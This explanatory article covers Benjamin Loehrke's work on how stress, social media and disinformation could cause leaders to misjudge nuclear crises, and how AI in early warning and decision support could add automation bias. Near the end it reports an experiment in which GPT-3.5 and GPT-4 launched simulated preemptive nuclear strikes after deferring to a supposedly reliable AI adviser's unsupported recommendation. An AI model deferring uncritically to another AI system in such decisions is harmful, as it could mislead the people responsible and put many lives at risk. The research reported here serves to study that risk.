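# Benjamin Loehrke on nuclear decision-making, AI and escalation risk

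## Who is Benjamin Loehrke, and what has he said about AI and nuclear weapons?

Benjamin Loehrke is a specialist in nuclear weapons policy and the senior program officer for nuclear weapons at the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a US organization. His main publication is *Three Tweets to Midnight* (Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, 2020), a book he edited with Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin, security scholars at Stanford University. The book grew out of two workshops and brings together psychologists, communication scholars and nuclear strategists to examine whether social media could help push a crisis between nuclear-armed states into war. Governments and researchers have since turned to a related problem, the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to detect attacks and advise the people who must respond. Loehrke has written very little about this, mostly with co-authors.

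The Stanley Center for Peace and Security describes Loehrke's job as designing, organizing and carrying out all of its work to halt the spread of nuclear weapons and avoid their use. It lists Loehrke's areas of expertise as arms control, nonproliferation (keeping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons), nuclear weapons strategy and defense budgeting, but not AI. An older biography from the center also includes Iran's nuclear program. Before joining the center, Loehrke was senior policy analyst at Ploughshares, a foundation that works on international security. According to the older biography, Loehrke designed advocacy strategy there and coordinated networks of experts who worked to prevent proliferation and shrink nuclear arsenals. Loehrke has a master's degree in public policy from the University of Maryland and a bachelor's degree in political science from Indiana University.

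People who run workshops put their names on forewords, summaries and joint chapters, and their employers publish a good deal that they did not write, which makes their own views hard to identify. Loehrke has called the Stanley Center for Peace and Security's *Adventures in Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) "our project", for example, but the stories in it belong to the practitioners who tell them. On AI, a text that Loehrke signed with two colleagues is evidence of a position all three could accept, while a chapter by another contributor to the book, or a paper that the center merely published, is evidence only of its own author's view.

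### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. In the United States, the response to a missile attack would run roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later in flight. Analysts compare the satellite and radar data, judge whether the attack is real and how large it is, and report up the chain of command. These satellites, radars and analysts make up the early-warning system. Senior officers and advisers then confer with the president and set out the options, which include waiting. If the president orders a strike, officers confirm the president's identity with a code and send the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and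 bombers.

An intercontinental ballistic missile needs about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Detection and assessment use up the first part of that time, and an order to fire the land-based missiles has to reach their crews before the warheads land. The president gets what is left. The organizers of the 2017 workshop put it at four minutes or less in some scenarios, in the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), citing the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis. (The foundation is the Stanley Center under its earlier name.)

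In *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, the closing chapter of the book, Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020) attribute much of this haste to the missiles in fixed silos on land. An attacker knows where the silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. That is the argument for "launch on warning", which means firing while the enemy's warheads are still in the air, on the evidence of sensors alone. If the sensors are wrong, the president will have launched a first strike instead of retaliating.

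AI could enter this sequence at several points. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* names early-warning sensors and decision support as the likely first uses in the United States. Decision support is software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, and leaves the choice to a person. Its present role is hard for outsiders to judge. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, writes in the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that very little is public about the options a president would see during an attack warning.

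US officials answer worries about automation with the phrase "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. The Air Force and Space Force officials in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* promised somewhat less, wanting people in the loop "or at least on" it. A person "on" the loop supervises a system and can step in, but the system does not have to wait for approval. The same officials ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons.

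Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in their chapter of the book, explain that strategists traditionally compared what a state would gain by striking first with what it would gain by striking second. When each side has weapons that would survive any attack, the difference is small and a state loses little by waiting. The difference grows if one side doubts that its weapons would survive. Its rival can see this and has to worry about a sudden attack, which gives the rival a reason to move early too.

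Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more severe because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended or foresaw. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke cite an example from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Some early-warning and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a state attacked them to win a conventional battle, its opponent might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike and decide to fire first. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) lists unintended escalation, accidents and decisions based on wrong information among the ways a nuclear war could start, even though deterrence makes it hard to imagine anyone rationally deciding to start one.

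### How a question about tweets became a book

The book began as a conversation in spring 2017, in a conference room at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Loehrke described the conversation three years later, when Jonathan Movroydis interviewed the three editors for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. President Trump was using Twitter to threaten North Korea over its nuclear arsenal, and the group asked whether a tweet could lead to nuclear war. Loehrke said scholars had studied the psychology of crises since late in the Cold War, but most of those studies came from another era. The speed and volume of information on social media might make known problems worse or create new ones.

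Loehrke, Lin and Trinkunas chaired a workshop on the question in October 2017, as part of the Stanley Foundation's annual Strategy for Peace Conference at the Airlie Center in Virginia. The attendance list had twenty-three people, including Acton, the psychologist Paul Slovic and John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Loehrke told Movroydis that the organizers arrived with general assumptions and left with a greater sense of the scale of the challenge. They had started with how a rival might misread a single tweet, and came away thinking about the whole "information ecosystem", their term for the media, platforms, producers and audiences through which information reaches publics and leaders.

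The Stanley Foundation presented the workshop's readout as the main findings "as interpreted by" the three chairs and the rapporteur, Danielle Jablanski, and added that the participants had neither reviewed nor approved it. Loehrke shares responsibility for the text with the other three, and no sentence in it is certainly Loehrke's own. An early version also circulated under the name of Conn (2017), who reposted it in *Three Tweets to Midnight* for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, with a note that the Stanley Foundation had written it. Devon Terrill, in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem*, dates the finished brief to February 2018.

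The readout is cautious. It acknowledges that it raises more questions than it answers, and it expresses doubt that anyone yet knows under what conditions online information could sway a nuclear decision. It does not mention AI. The only automation it covers is bots (automated social media accounts) and the algorithms that platforms use to steer users toward agreeable messages.

The Stanley Center, the Hoover Institution and the Stanford security center then commissioned a series of papers and held a second workshop at Hoover. Loehrke described the forty participants as experts in psychology, information warfare, cybersecurity, international relations and nuclear strategy. Hoover Institution Press published the result in 2020. Its broad argument is that leaders under stress and flooded with unverified information may fall back on mental shortcuts when they most need to deliberate.

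The volume has fourteen contributors and ten chapters. Loehrke co-wrote only the last chapter, with Trinkunas and Lin. Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas wrote the first. The Stanley Center for Peace and Security held an online discussion of the book in April 2020. According to the center's *Three Tweets To Midnight* (2020), two of the contributors gave the presentations, and Loehrke was co-editor and the contact for the event.

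### What Loehrke has said about AI

On November 16, 2024, Loehrke began a thread on the social network Bluesky with the words "Observe the 'such as.'" He wrote that people who write about emerging technologies and nuclear policy have trouble defining their terms. As a shortcut, they write "such as" followed by "a rowdy collection of mostly unrelated technologies". Three short posts then labeled examples. One was "The AI + bio 'such as'", another involved space and things "super-fast" and "additive", and in the last, the list went "quantum".

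The joke's serious point is that different technologies could affect nuclear risk in different ways. An AI system that reads radar data could raise a false alarm, while a very fast missile could shorten the time to decide. Advances in biology would have to work through some other route. A prediction that "emerging technologies" will destabilize deterrence is therefore too vague to check. Loehrke accurately admitted that "we" employ this shortcut. The 2020 chapter by Trinkunas and colleagues refers to "emerging military technologies such as" long-range precision strike systems, cyberwarfare and antisatellite weapons, though it also explains that all three threaten the sensors and warning networks that nuclear forces use.

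Loehrke says little about AI itself in the thread. He does not say whether AI would make false alarms more or less likely, which parts of NC3 should do without it, or what a human in the loop would achieve. He posted the thread on the day the US and Chinese leaders met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). His posts do not refer to that meeting, so the timing may be a coincidence.

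In an earlier post, from October 2023, Loehrke looked forward to reading a novel about John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on both the atomic bomb and the early computer. Loehrke wrote that people in the field spend much of their time on the limits of rationality and on "what happens when technology escapes our ability to understand it". The post does not mention AI in early warning, and it would be a stretch to call it a view on that subject. Loehrke did not mention AI at all in the 2020 interview with Movroydis.

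Searches on AI and early warning found no article, panel talk, podcast or press quotation in which Loehrke states a personal position. He made his more substantial statements jointly with others.

The most specific statement is in the book's closing chapter, where Trinkunas and colleagues wrote that AI and machine learning, together with sensors that are now everywhere, have a growing potential to reveal the locations of ballistic missile submarines and mobile missile launchers. Those weapons survive a first strike only because they are hard to find. If an enemy could find them, their owner could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to shoot early. The passage therefore links AI to crisis stability through the search for the other side's weapons. It does not cover AI that interprets a warning or advises a president, and it takes up two sentences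 of a twenty-two-page chapter.

It is also hard to reconcile with advice later in the same chapter. To give presidents more time, the authors suggest dropping the requirement to be able to launch on warning, eliminating the silo-based missiles, or moving to a less vulnerable arrangement such as mobile launchers, though they had just described mobile launchers as increasingly easy to find. They also favor modernizing command and control to give leaders better information and more time, and requiring more than one person to agree to any order for nuclear use. As an example, they cite Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman's proposal that the secretary of defense and the attorney general both have to agree before a president could initiate a nuclear strike. The three authors make all these recommendations jointly, and none depends on AI.

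The other joint statement covers AI but not nuclear weapons. In August 2019 the Stanley Center, the Stimson Center (a Washington think tank) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held a two-day workshop on military AI at UN headquarters in New York. The resulting papers, UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came out the following year, and UNODA's *New Paper* (2020) announced them on June 3. Loehrke signed the foreword with Brian Finlay of Stimson and Chris King of UNODA. They warned that AI could threaten peace between states if some of its uses proved unsafe, sped up conflicts or weakened human control over war. UNODA uses nearly the same sentence in its own overview of the publication, so the wording looks more like something the three institutions agreed on than Loehrke's own.

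Melanie Sisson and Jennifer Spindel wrote the passages on nuclear systems that follow that foreword, though readers could easily credit them to Loehrke. Sisson, of the Stimson Center, summarized the discussion for UNODA and its partners. She reported that participants debated whether anyone could use AI to hack or corrupt command systems, including early warning for nuclear weapons, and worried that leaders would act too quickly on information that a machine had put together. Spindel, of the University of New Hampshire, wrote the introduction on AI and nuclear stability. Those passages come much closer to the question of AI in NC3 than anything Loehrke has published alone.

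## Why does Loehrke think leaders may misjudge a nuclear crisis?

Loehrke's reasons are more psychological than technological. He told Movroydis that nuclear policy "rests on the assumption" that leaders can interpret information cautiously, deliberate, communicate and get through a crisis without using nuclear weapons. He thinks Cold War history makes that assumption frightening to rely on, and that the modern flow of information does not help.

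Deterrence depends on sound judgment by the leaders on both sides. A threat to retaliate works only if the leader on the other side notices it, understands what would trigger it and is calm enough to weigh the consequences. Leaders who misread each other can end up in a war that both wanted to avoid, even if their weapons and warning systems work perfectly.

### Stress, shortcuts and overload

Loehrke argues first that stress makes leaders think less well. People under stress turn to heuristics, mental shortcuts that spare them from weighing each piece of evidence. Loehrke called this a normal response, but one with "obvious hazards for national security decisions". A leader who relies on shortcuts is quicker to reject information that contradicts beliefs held before the crisis, and more likely to misinterpret what the adversary is communicating. For example, a president already convinced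 that a rival plans to attack may see an offer of talks as a way to buy time, and a routine military exercise as the start of the attack.

Leaders also receive more outside information than usual in a crisis, and some of it is false. Loehrke said that their "mental bandwidth" shrinks just as this information arrives, and that the gap between the two "seems like it is widening". He offered this as an impression and cited no measurements.

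In the Stanley Foundation readout of the 2017 workshop, for which Loehrke shares responsibility, the organizers drew on the work of the political scientist Alexander George. They wrote that stress narrows attention, closes people off to information that challenges them and leads them to consider fewer alternatives. They also cited prospect theory, which predicts that people who believe they are losing will take gambles they would otherwise refuse. A leader who expects to lose a war, or to lose power at home, might therefore accept a risk of nuclear escalation that would have seemed absurd a month earlier.

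Slovic and Lin (2020), who also contributed to the workshop and the book, tried to explain why social media in particular would make this worse. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, they distinguish fast thinking, which relies on intuition, from slow thinking, which relies on analysis and often on numbers. Fast thinking works well in familiar situations, but no living leader has experience of nuclear war, and intuition handles its scale badly. Slovic and Lin describe "psychic numbing", in which each additional life at risk seems to matter less than the one before, so that a threat to eighty-eight people feels much like a threat to eighty-seven. A planner affected this way could approve an attack that would kill millions and sincerely believe that it respected the laws of war.

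Social media messages are short, full of images and almost constant, so Slovic and Lin infer that people will tend to process them with fast thinking. They expect the same of heads of state who use the platforms, and conclude that this may make rash action and premature nuclear use more likely. That is a lot to infer from the format of the messages. In the book's closing chapter, Trinkunas and colleagues, including Loehrke, concede that academic studies of the link between social media and heuristic thinking are "few and far between". They also mention research suggesting that people think more slowly and reflectively when the stakes are high and the matter affects them personally. Few decisions fit that description better than one about nuclear weapons, so social media's effect could be weakest in the decisions where it would do the most harm. The three authors leave the question open.

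### What the models of crisis stability assume

In the same chapter, Loehrke, Trinkunas and Lin make a broader criticism of the rational-actor models that strategists usually use to analyze crisis stability. In these models, each government weighs the benefits and drawbacks of its options. The three accept that the models leave some room for misperception and miscalculation, but object that they still tend to assume leaders will decide analytically, on the best available evidence and with the national interest foremost in mind.

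That assumption can fail if stress impairs a leader's reasoning, or if a leader reasons well from false evidence. Loehrke spoke to Movroydis mostly about the reasoning. The chapter also describes how the evidence has changed. During the Cold War, leaders got their information from military and intelligence services that tried to verify it, and the public got its news from editors and officials. The authors acknowledge that the services made many errors and that the editors and officials sometimes aimed at consistency more than truth.

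Today anyone can publish to a global audience at almost no cost. Checking a story takes time and money, so a false one often spreads first, and people may have heard it from friends they trust before the correction arrives. False stories can also reach a leader directly. The three authors point out that new information now enters "very close to the top of a decision chain", sometimes in the leader's own office and after the professionals have finished their work.

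The book's best example of this is from the 2017 British election campaign, when moderate Labour officials placed Facebook advertisements that only party leader Jeremy Corbyn, his closest aides and left-wing activists would see. Corbyn's circle wrongly believed that voters everywhere were seeing the messages it preferred. Trinkunas told Movroydis that platforms could target groups of fifty or fewer, and that a similar operation against other political leaders seemed quite practical. The episode shows that people can manipulate what a particular politician sees, but it involved no danger, no foreign adversary and no intelligence service that could correct the false impression.

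The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) suggests that nuclear commanders' near-total reliance on classified channels might once have limited the influence of false reports. But with a president announcing policy on Twitter, the institute was no longer sure that commanders would stay separated from social media.

In *Retweets to Midnight*, the book's opening chapter, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 happening today. President Kennedy had days to deliberate in private before telling the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He might not have had those days if amateur analysts had been searching for evidence and crowds had been reacting online. Nobody can test this claim, but secrecy did give Kennedy valuable time.

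### The half hour

In the joint interview, Trinkunas said a US leader has "thirty minutes or so" to decide whether to fire the country's land-based missiles before an attack seriously damages them, and that this pressure is likely to push the leader into heuristic thinking. That figure, the best known for time pressure, is the incoming missiles' flight time, and the leader would have much less time to decide.

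Slovic and Lin call time pressure the "biggest distortion of all" on rational decision-making about nuclear weapons. However high the stakes, leaders can't use slow thinking if they have no time for it. Slovic and Lin trace the pressure mainly to the option of launching on warning, as does the closing chapter.

But this problem is decades older than Twitter. The organizers of the 2017 workshop thought online information was most likely to matter early in a crisis, or even before it starts. A president with a few minutes to respond to a radar report would probably not spend them reading posts, but over days, weeks or years, online information could shape a leader's picture of the enemy. The final decision might then depend largely on that picture, because there would be no time to form another. A president looking at an ambiguous warning has to judge, mostly from existing beliefs, whether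 the rival would really attack now.

Loehrke gave Movroydis an example of this slow influence, citing research by Kate Starbird of the University of Washington on how Russian social media campaigns cultivated hostility to NATO on both the far left and the far right. He said this was not itself a crisis, but if it went on long enough, it could strain the allies' commitment to defend one another, on which NATO's deterrence depends.

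### Two episodes on Twitter

In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, read a false news story about Israel and replied on Twitter. According to the 2017 readout, the story was about an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, though Trinkunas later described it as an accusation that Pakistan supported the Islamic State. Asif wrote that Israel's defense minister was threatening nuclear retaliation over Pakistan's presumed role in Syria, and added, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too."

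This is a very clear case of the failure that worries the three editors. An invented story reached Asif, a senior Pakistani official, and before anyone had checked it, he reminded Israel that Pakistan has nuclear weapons. The case is weaker evidence for what Loehrke says about stress, because Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis and nothing forced Asif to reply quickly. The exchange did not lead to any use of nuclear weapons.

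The 2017 confrontation between the United States and North Korea lasted much longer and was more dangerous. Freedman and Williams, strategy scholars who published a book on digital information campaigns in 2023, recount its course. In January, before taking office, Trump tweeted that North Korea would not get a nuclear weapon able to reach the United States. Kim Jong-un kept testing. In August Trump promised "fire and fury" in remarks to journalists, and three days later he tweeted that military options were "locked and loaded". Polls near the height of the crisis found 60 to 75 percent of Americans worried about war within six months. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that November that he would be "very worried about a miscalculation" if the tweets continued.

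Freedman and Williams see the greatest danger in Trump's plan to announce on Twitter an order for the families of the 28,500 US troops in South Korea to leave. Governments move families out when they expect fighting, so North Korea would probably have taken the order as a sign of imminent attack. Others talked Trump out of sending the tweet. In March 2018 he accepted an invitation to meet Kim, and they held a summit in Singapore that June. The crisis passed without the use of nuclear weapons.

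McKeon's fear was reasonable, but the episode only weakly supports the idea that social media causes misjudgment. Trump made the "fire and fury" threat aloud, and an evacuation order would have been alarming in a press release too. Twitter made it easier for a president to announce such a step before officials had considered it, but this time people around the president stopped it in time. Kim said in his 2018 New Year's address that the United States was deterred, which one would not expect from a leader who had mistaken the tweets for the start of a war.

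Williams writes in *Escalation by Tweet* that officials' tweets may reduce misperception by giving foreign governments a better view of US decision-making, but may also confuse those governments and give them reasons to escalate.

### How much can false information do?

Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke confine the book's findings to misperception, miscalculation and inadvertent war because information does not cancel differences in material power. A weak state that runs a clever influence campaign is still weak, and a great power can retaliate if the campaign goes too far.

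They also warn that disinformation can mislead the government that spreads it. Loehrke explained this to Movroydis using Jeffrey Lewis's chapter of the book. A government spreads a false story to win support at home, its own elites come to believe it, and they then make policy in response. Lewis's two cases are the Russian accusation that the United States had placed tactical nuclear weapons in Romania and the claim that Russia plans to use nuclear weapons early in a war to frighten NATO into stopping. Loehrke noted that Lewis was "not conclusive".

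The closing chapter lists this rebound among the limits because it may persuade governments to hold back. But until it does, leaders who believe their own side's propaganda have one more way to misjudge a crisis.

The political communication scholar Ben O'Loughlin is the most skeptical contributor. In *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises* (2020), he argues that people understand international events through long-standing stories about who their country and its rivals are, and that social media mostly reveal those stories. He cites a review of forty-nine field experiments in which political campaigns had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. He acknowledges that this average could hide some voters moving further apart.

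O'Loughlin's evidence exposes a tension in Loehrke's argument but does not refute it, because the argument is about leaders more than voters. If leaders under stress reject whatever contradicts their beliefs, they should be hard to fool with a false story that conflicts with those beliefs. A false story that confirms their beliefs, such as a report of aggression by a country they already distrust, would be more dangerous. Disinformation would then harden existing views more often than it changed them, which could still be serious in a crisis where someone has to back down.

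Freedman and Williams reached a similar conclusion from four cases: the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US–Iran confrontation of 2020, Chinese messaging about COVID-19, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. They found that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis" and that military options, economic risks and political stakes mattered more. Campaigns worked best on domestic audiences, where they could create pressure on a leader to escalate. Freedman and Williams do describe one tweet that set off a diplomatic dispute by itself, though the dispute did not involve military force. In 2018 Canada's foreign minister criticized the arrest of a Saudi activist, and Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador, halted flights and recalled its students.

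### India and Pakistan in 2025

The hardest test since the book appeared came in May 2025. India blamed Pakistan for an attack that killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and struck targets in Pakistan on May 7. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, from the think tank BASIC, calls the ensuing conflict the two countries' most severe military confrontation since their 1971 war. They exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire, all with conventional warheads, for four days before a ceasefire (Kimball and Liang, 2025, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*).

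The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the scale on which false information spread unprecedented. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) examined 437 posts on X. Verified accounts had published 179 of them, and only 73 carried a user-written correction. AI had made the fakes easier to produce. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Wan (2026) writes that mainstream media in both countries broadcast artificially generated content about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets.

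When CNN asked Asif, who was defense minister again, for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he said it was "all over social media", according to International Policy Digest. At least one widely shared clip of such a shoot-down came from a video game.

Wan believes that the disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into a longer conflict, possibly a nuclear one. India's chief of defense staff said that the armed forces had devoted substantial resources to countering it, and the Times of India put this at 15 percent of their time. This is good evidence of overload, but it doesn't show that a false report changed a decision in either capital. SIPRI's emphasis has varied. In 2025, it warned that disinformation combined with strikes on nuclear-related military sites had risked a nuclear crisis, as ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* reported.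 A year later, it stressed that both governments had deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but still warned of rapid escalation in future, in a passage quoted by Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*.

The clearest possible misreading in those four days followed India's missile strike on the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate". The political scientist Christopher Clary told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that Pakistan may have perceived the strike as more dangerous than India intended. This fits what Loehrke says about leaders misinterpreting an adversary, though social media may have played no part.

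BASIC attributes the de-escalation to a shared fear of nuclear war and to "mutual confidence", each side's belief that the other would neither force a humiliating defeat on it nor use nuclear weapons. If BASIC is right, high stakes made these leaders more careful, as Trinkunas and colleagues had thought possible. But they also had days to make decisions and American diplomats working to end the fighting, and a president told that missiles are half an hour away would have neither.

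## What changes when AI supplies the warning or the advice?

Loehrke's published argument about crisis psychology concerns social media, but others have extended it to AI, including his two co-editors, Trinkunas and Lin. Trinkunas said on the Texas National Security Review's podcast *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* that the incidents in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, such as the Pakistani minister's nuclear threat, made him and Lin wonder what other new technologies might do to a crisis. In spring 2026 they published a roundtable in the same journal, with essays by several scholars on AI, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles.

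The Stanley Center, Loehrke's employer, took an interest in the subject earlier. It republished *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), an article by the defense analyst Elsa Kania from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green thank the center, under its old name, for holding a workshop on their draft in January 2018.

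Trinkunas and Lin (2026) keep the book's psychological account of decision-making in their *Introduction* to the roundtable. They expect many new technologies to worsen time pressure and overload, but they also think reliable AI could sift incoming data and help leaders "discern signals within the noise". That would relieve the overload that worries Loehrke.

AI could also give leaders a new shortcut. An officer who is short of time may accept the machine's answer instead of weighing the evidence. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Officials have some reason to doubt a rumor on social media, but a warning from their own system has official backing and perhaps years of good performance behind it.

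### Petrov, the Patriot and the Vincennes

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch when a satellite warning system reported, with "highest" confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and recalled "a funny feeling in my gut". He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Kania attributes his judgment to his understanding that a real American attack would involve far more than a few missiles.

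The satellites had detected flashes, which the software turned into the words "launch" and "missile strike" on Petrov's screen. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that if the screen had read "flash", he would have seen more clearly how weak the evidence was, though he would have needed more time to interpret it.

Petrov resisted automation bias, so his case shows only what might have happened if a more trusting officer had been on duty. Kania's example of people who did trust a faulty machine comes from conventional weapons. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Army research that Horowitz and colleagues cite.

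Kania's other case is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. She writes that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they are right, the crew's mistake was algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Because the basic facts are disputed, the Vincennes is poor evidence for automation bias. The case is also a reason not to make Petrov's distrust a general rule, since distrust worked in 1983 only because the alarm was false.

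A system's good record can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of this bias among people using consistently accurate systems than among people using systems whose accuracy varied. People would be prone to the same bias with an early-warning system that had run for years without an error, even though it would never have had to detect a real nuclear attack.

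### More time or less?

Horowitz and colleagues think automation could either help or hurt. Software that sorts sensor data quickly could expose a false alarm sooner. If orders reached missile crews faster, a president could wait longer before deciding. But a faster launch process has fewer steps at which someone could catch a mistake, and forces that fight at machine speed could escalate a conflict unintentionally.

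Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI could shorten decision times even if it isn't installed in nuclear systems. If AI speeds up conventional forces, leaders may feel they have to react faster too. They add that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a leader toward acting. Faster analysis therefore helps only if leaders use the time it saves to think.

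The Soviet Union tried using computers for advice on nuclear strategy more than forty years ago. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB program meant to track the balance of power with the United States and signal when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fit the leadership's existing belief that the Americans wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's output then reinforced that belief. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust numbers. In 1983 Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, fearing it was the start of an attack. Loehrke had described how a government can come to believe its own disinformation, and VRYAN had a similar effect without anyone spreading a false story in public.

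Modern AI can process far more data than VRYAN could. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop Again* that optimists expect this to make early warning more accurate, while pessimists reply that a system would have hardly any real data on nuclear war to learn from. Developers can generate artificial data from simulations and war games, but Trinkunas and Lin warn that this may introduce new errors.

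On the Texas National Security Review podcast, the hosts asked Trinkunas whether the main danger was bad data, misplaced trust or speed. He said all three mattered and that people think too little about bad data. He put less emphasis on automation bias, because armed forces have been adapting to automation since at least the Second World War.

### What does a second warning add?

The value of a warning depends partly on whether it contains new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance an enemy has just launched an attack is 1 in 10,000. A sensor catches 99 percent of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. If the sensor sounds an alarm, how likely is it that the attack is real?

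Imagine a million such moments. An attack is under way in 100 of them, and the sensor catches 99. In the other 999,900 moments it gives about 1,000 false alarms. So only 99 out of about 1,099 alarms are real, or 9 percent. The same calculation as a formula is:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Then a second sensor with the same error rates also sounds an alarm. If the two sensors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, repeating the calculation with 9 percent as the starting point gives a chance of about 99 percent.

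Suppose instead that the second report is an AI program's summary of the first sensor's data, which concludes that an attack is under way. The program would have produced the same summary from a false alarm, so the second report adds no evidence, and the chance of an attack is still about 9 percent. A president who mistook the summary for a second sensor's reading would put the chance at 99 percent. A 9 percent chance of nuclear attack is still terrifying, and the calculation doesn't settle what a president should do, but there is far more reason to wait than there would be at 99 percent.

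AI could add information if it interpreted the raw data better than the existing software. If it cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, a single alarm would imply about a 50 percent chance of an attack. Governments can also choose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. If a sensor caught 99.9 percent of attacks but gave false alarms 1 percent of the time, a single alarm would imply only about a 1 percent chance of an attack.

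The starting estimate matters as much as the sensor. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, the original sensor's alarm raises it to about 50 percent, the same as Petrov's estimate. Leaders draw the starting estimate from their existing picture of the enemy, not from an instrument, and online information may have helped to shape that picture.

### Experiments with people

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis came close to testing the mistake in this example. In the first part, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system, though the researcher controlled its contents. The assessment drew on the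 same 25 indicators, so it added no evidence.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI advice. Of those who had seen the AI make one obvious error in an earlier crisis, 9.1 percent launched, so that error seems to have been enough to make people check its advice.

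The study was small, and 31.4 percent of one group is only about a dozen people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only one scenario tested the effect. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so people might have deferred to any adviser with a perfect record. Deferring was not entirely unreasonable, because a system that had been right four times might have been better than a novice at reading the indicators, although four correct answers are very little evidence on which to start a nuclear war.

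In the second part, two language models replaced the people. Without AI advice, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the fifth crisis in any of ten runs. With advice from the previously reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to doubt that one AI system checking another would act like the independent second sensor in the example.

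In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

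The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Cadets and the public both rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did (3.9 percent of trials against 9.0 percent), but rejected correct advice almost as often (44.4 percent against 45.1 percent).

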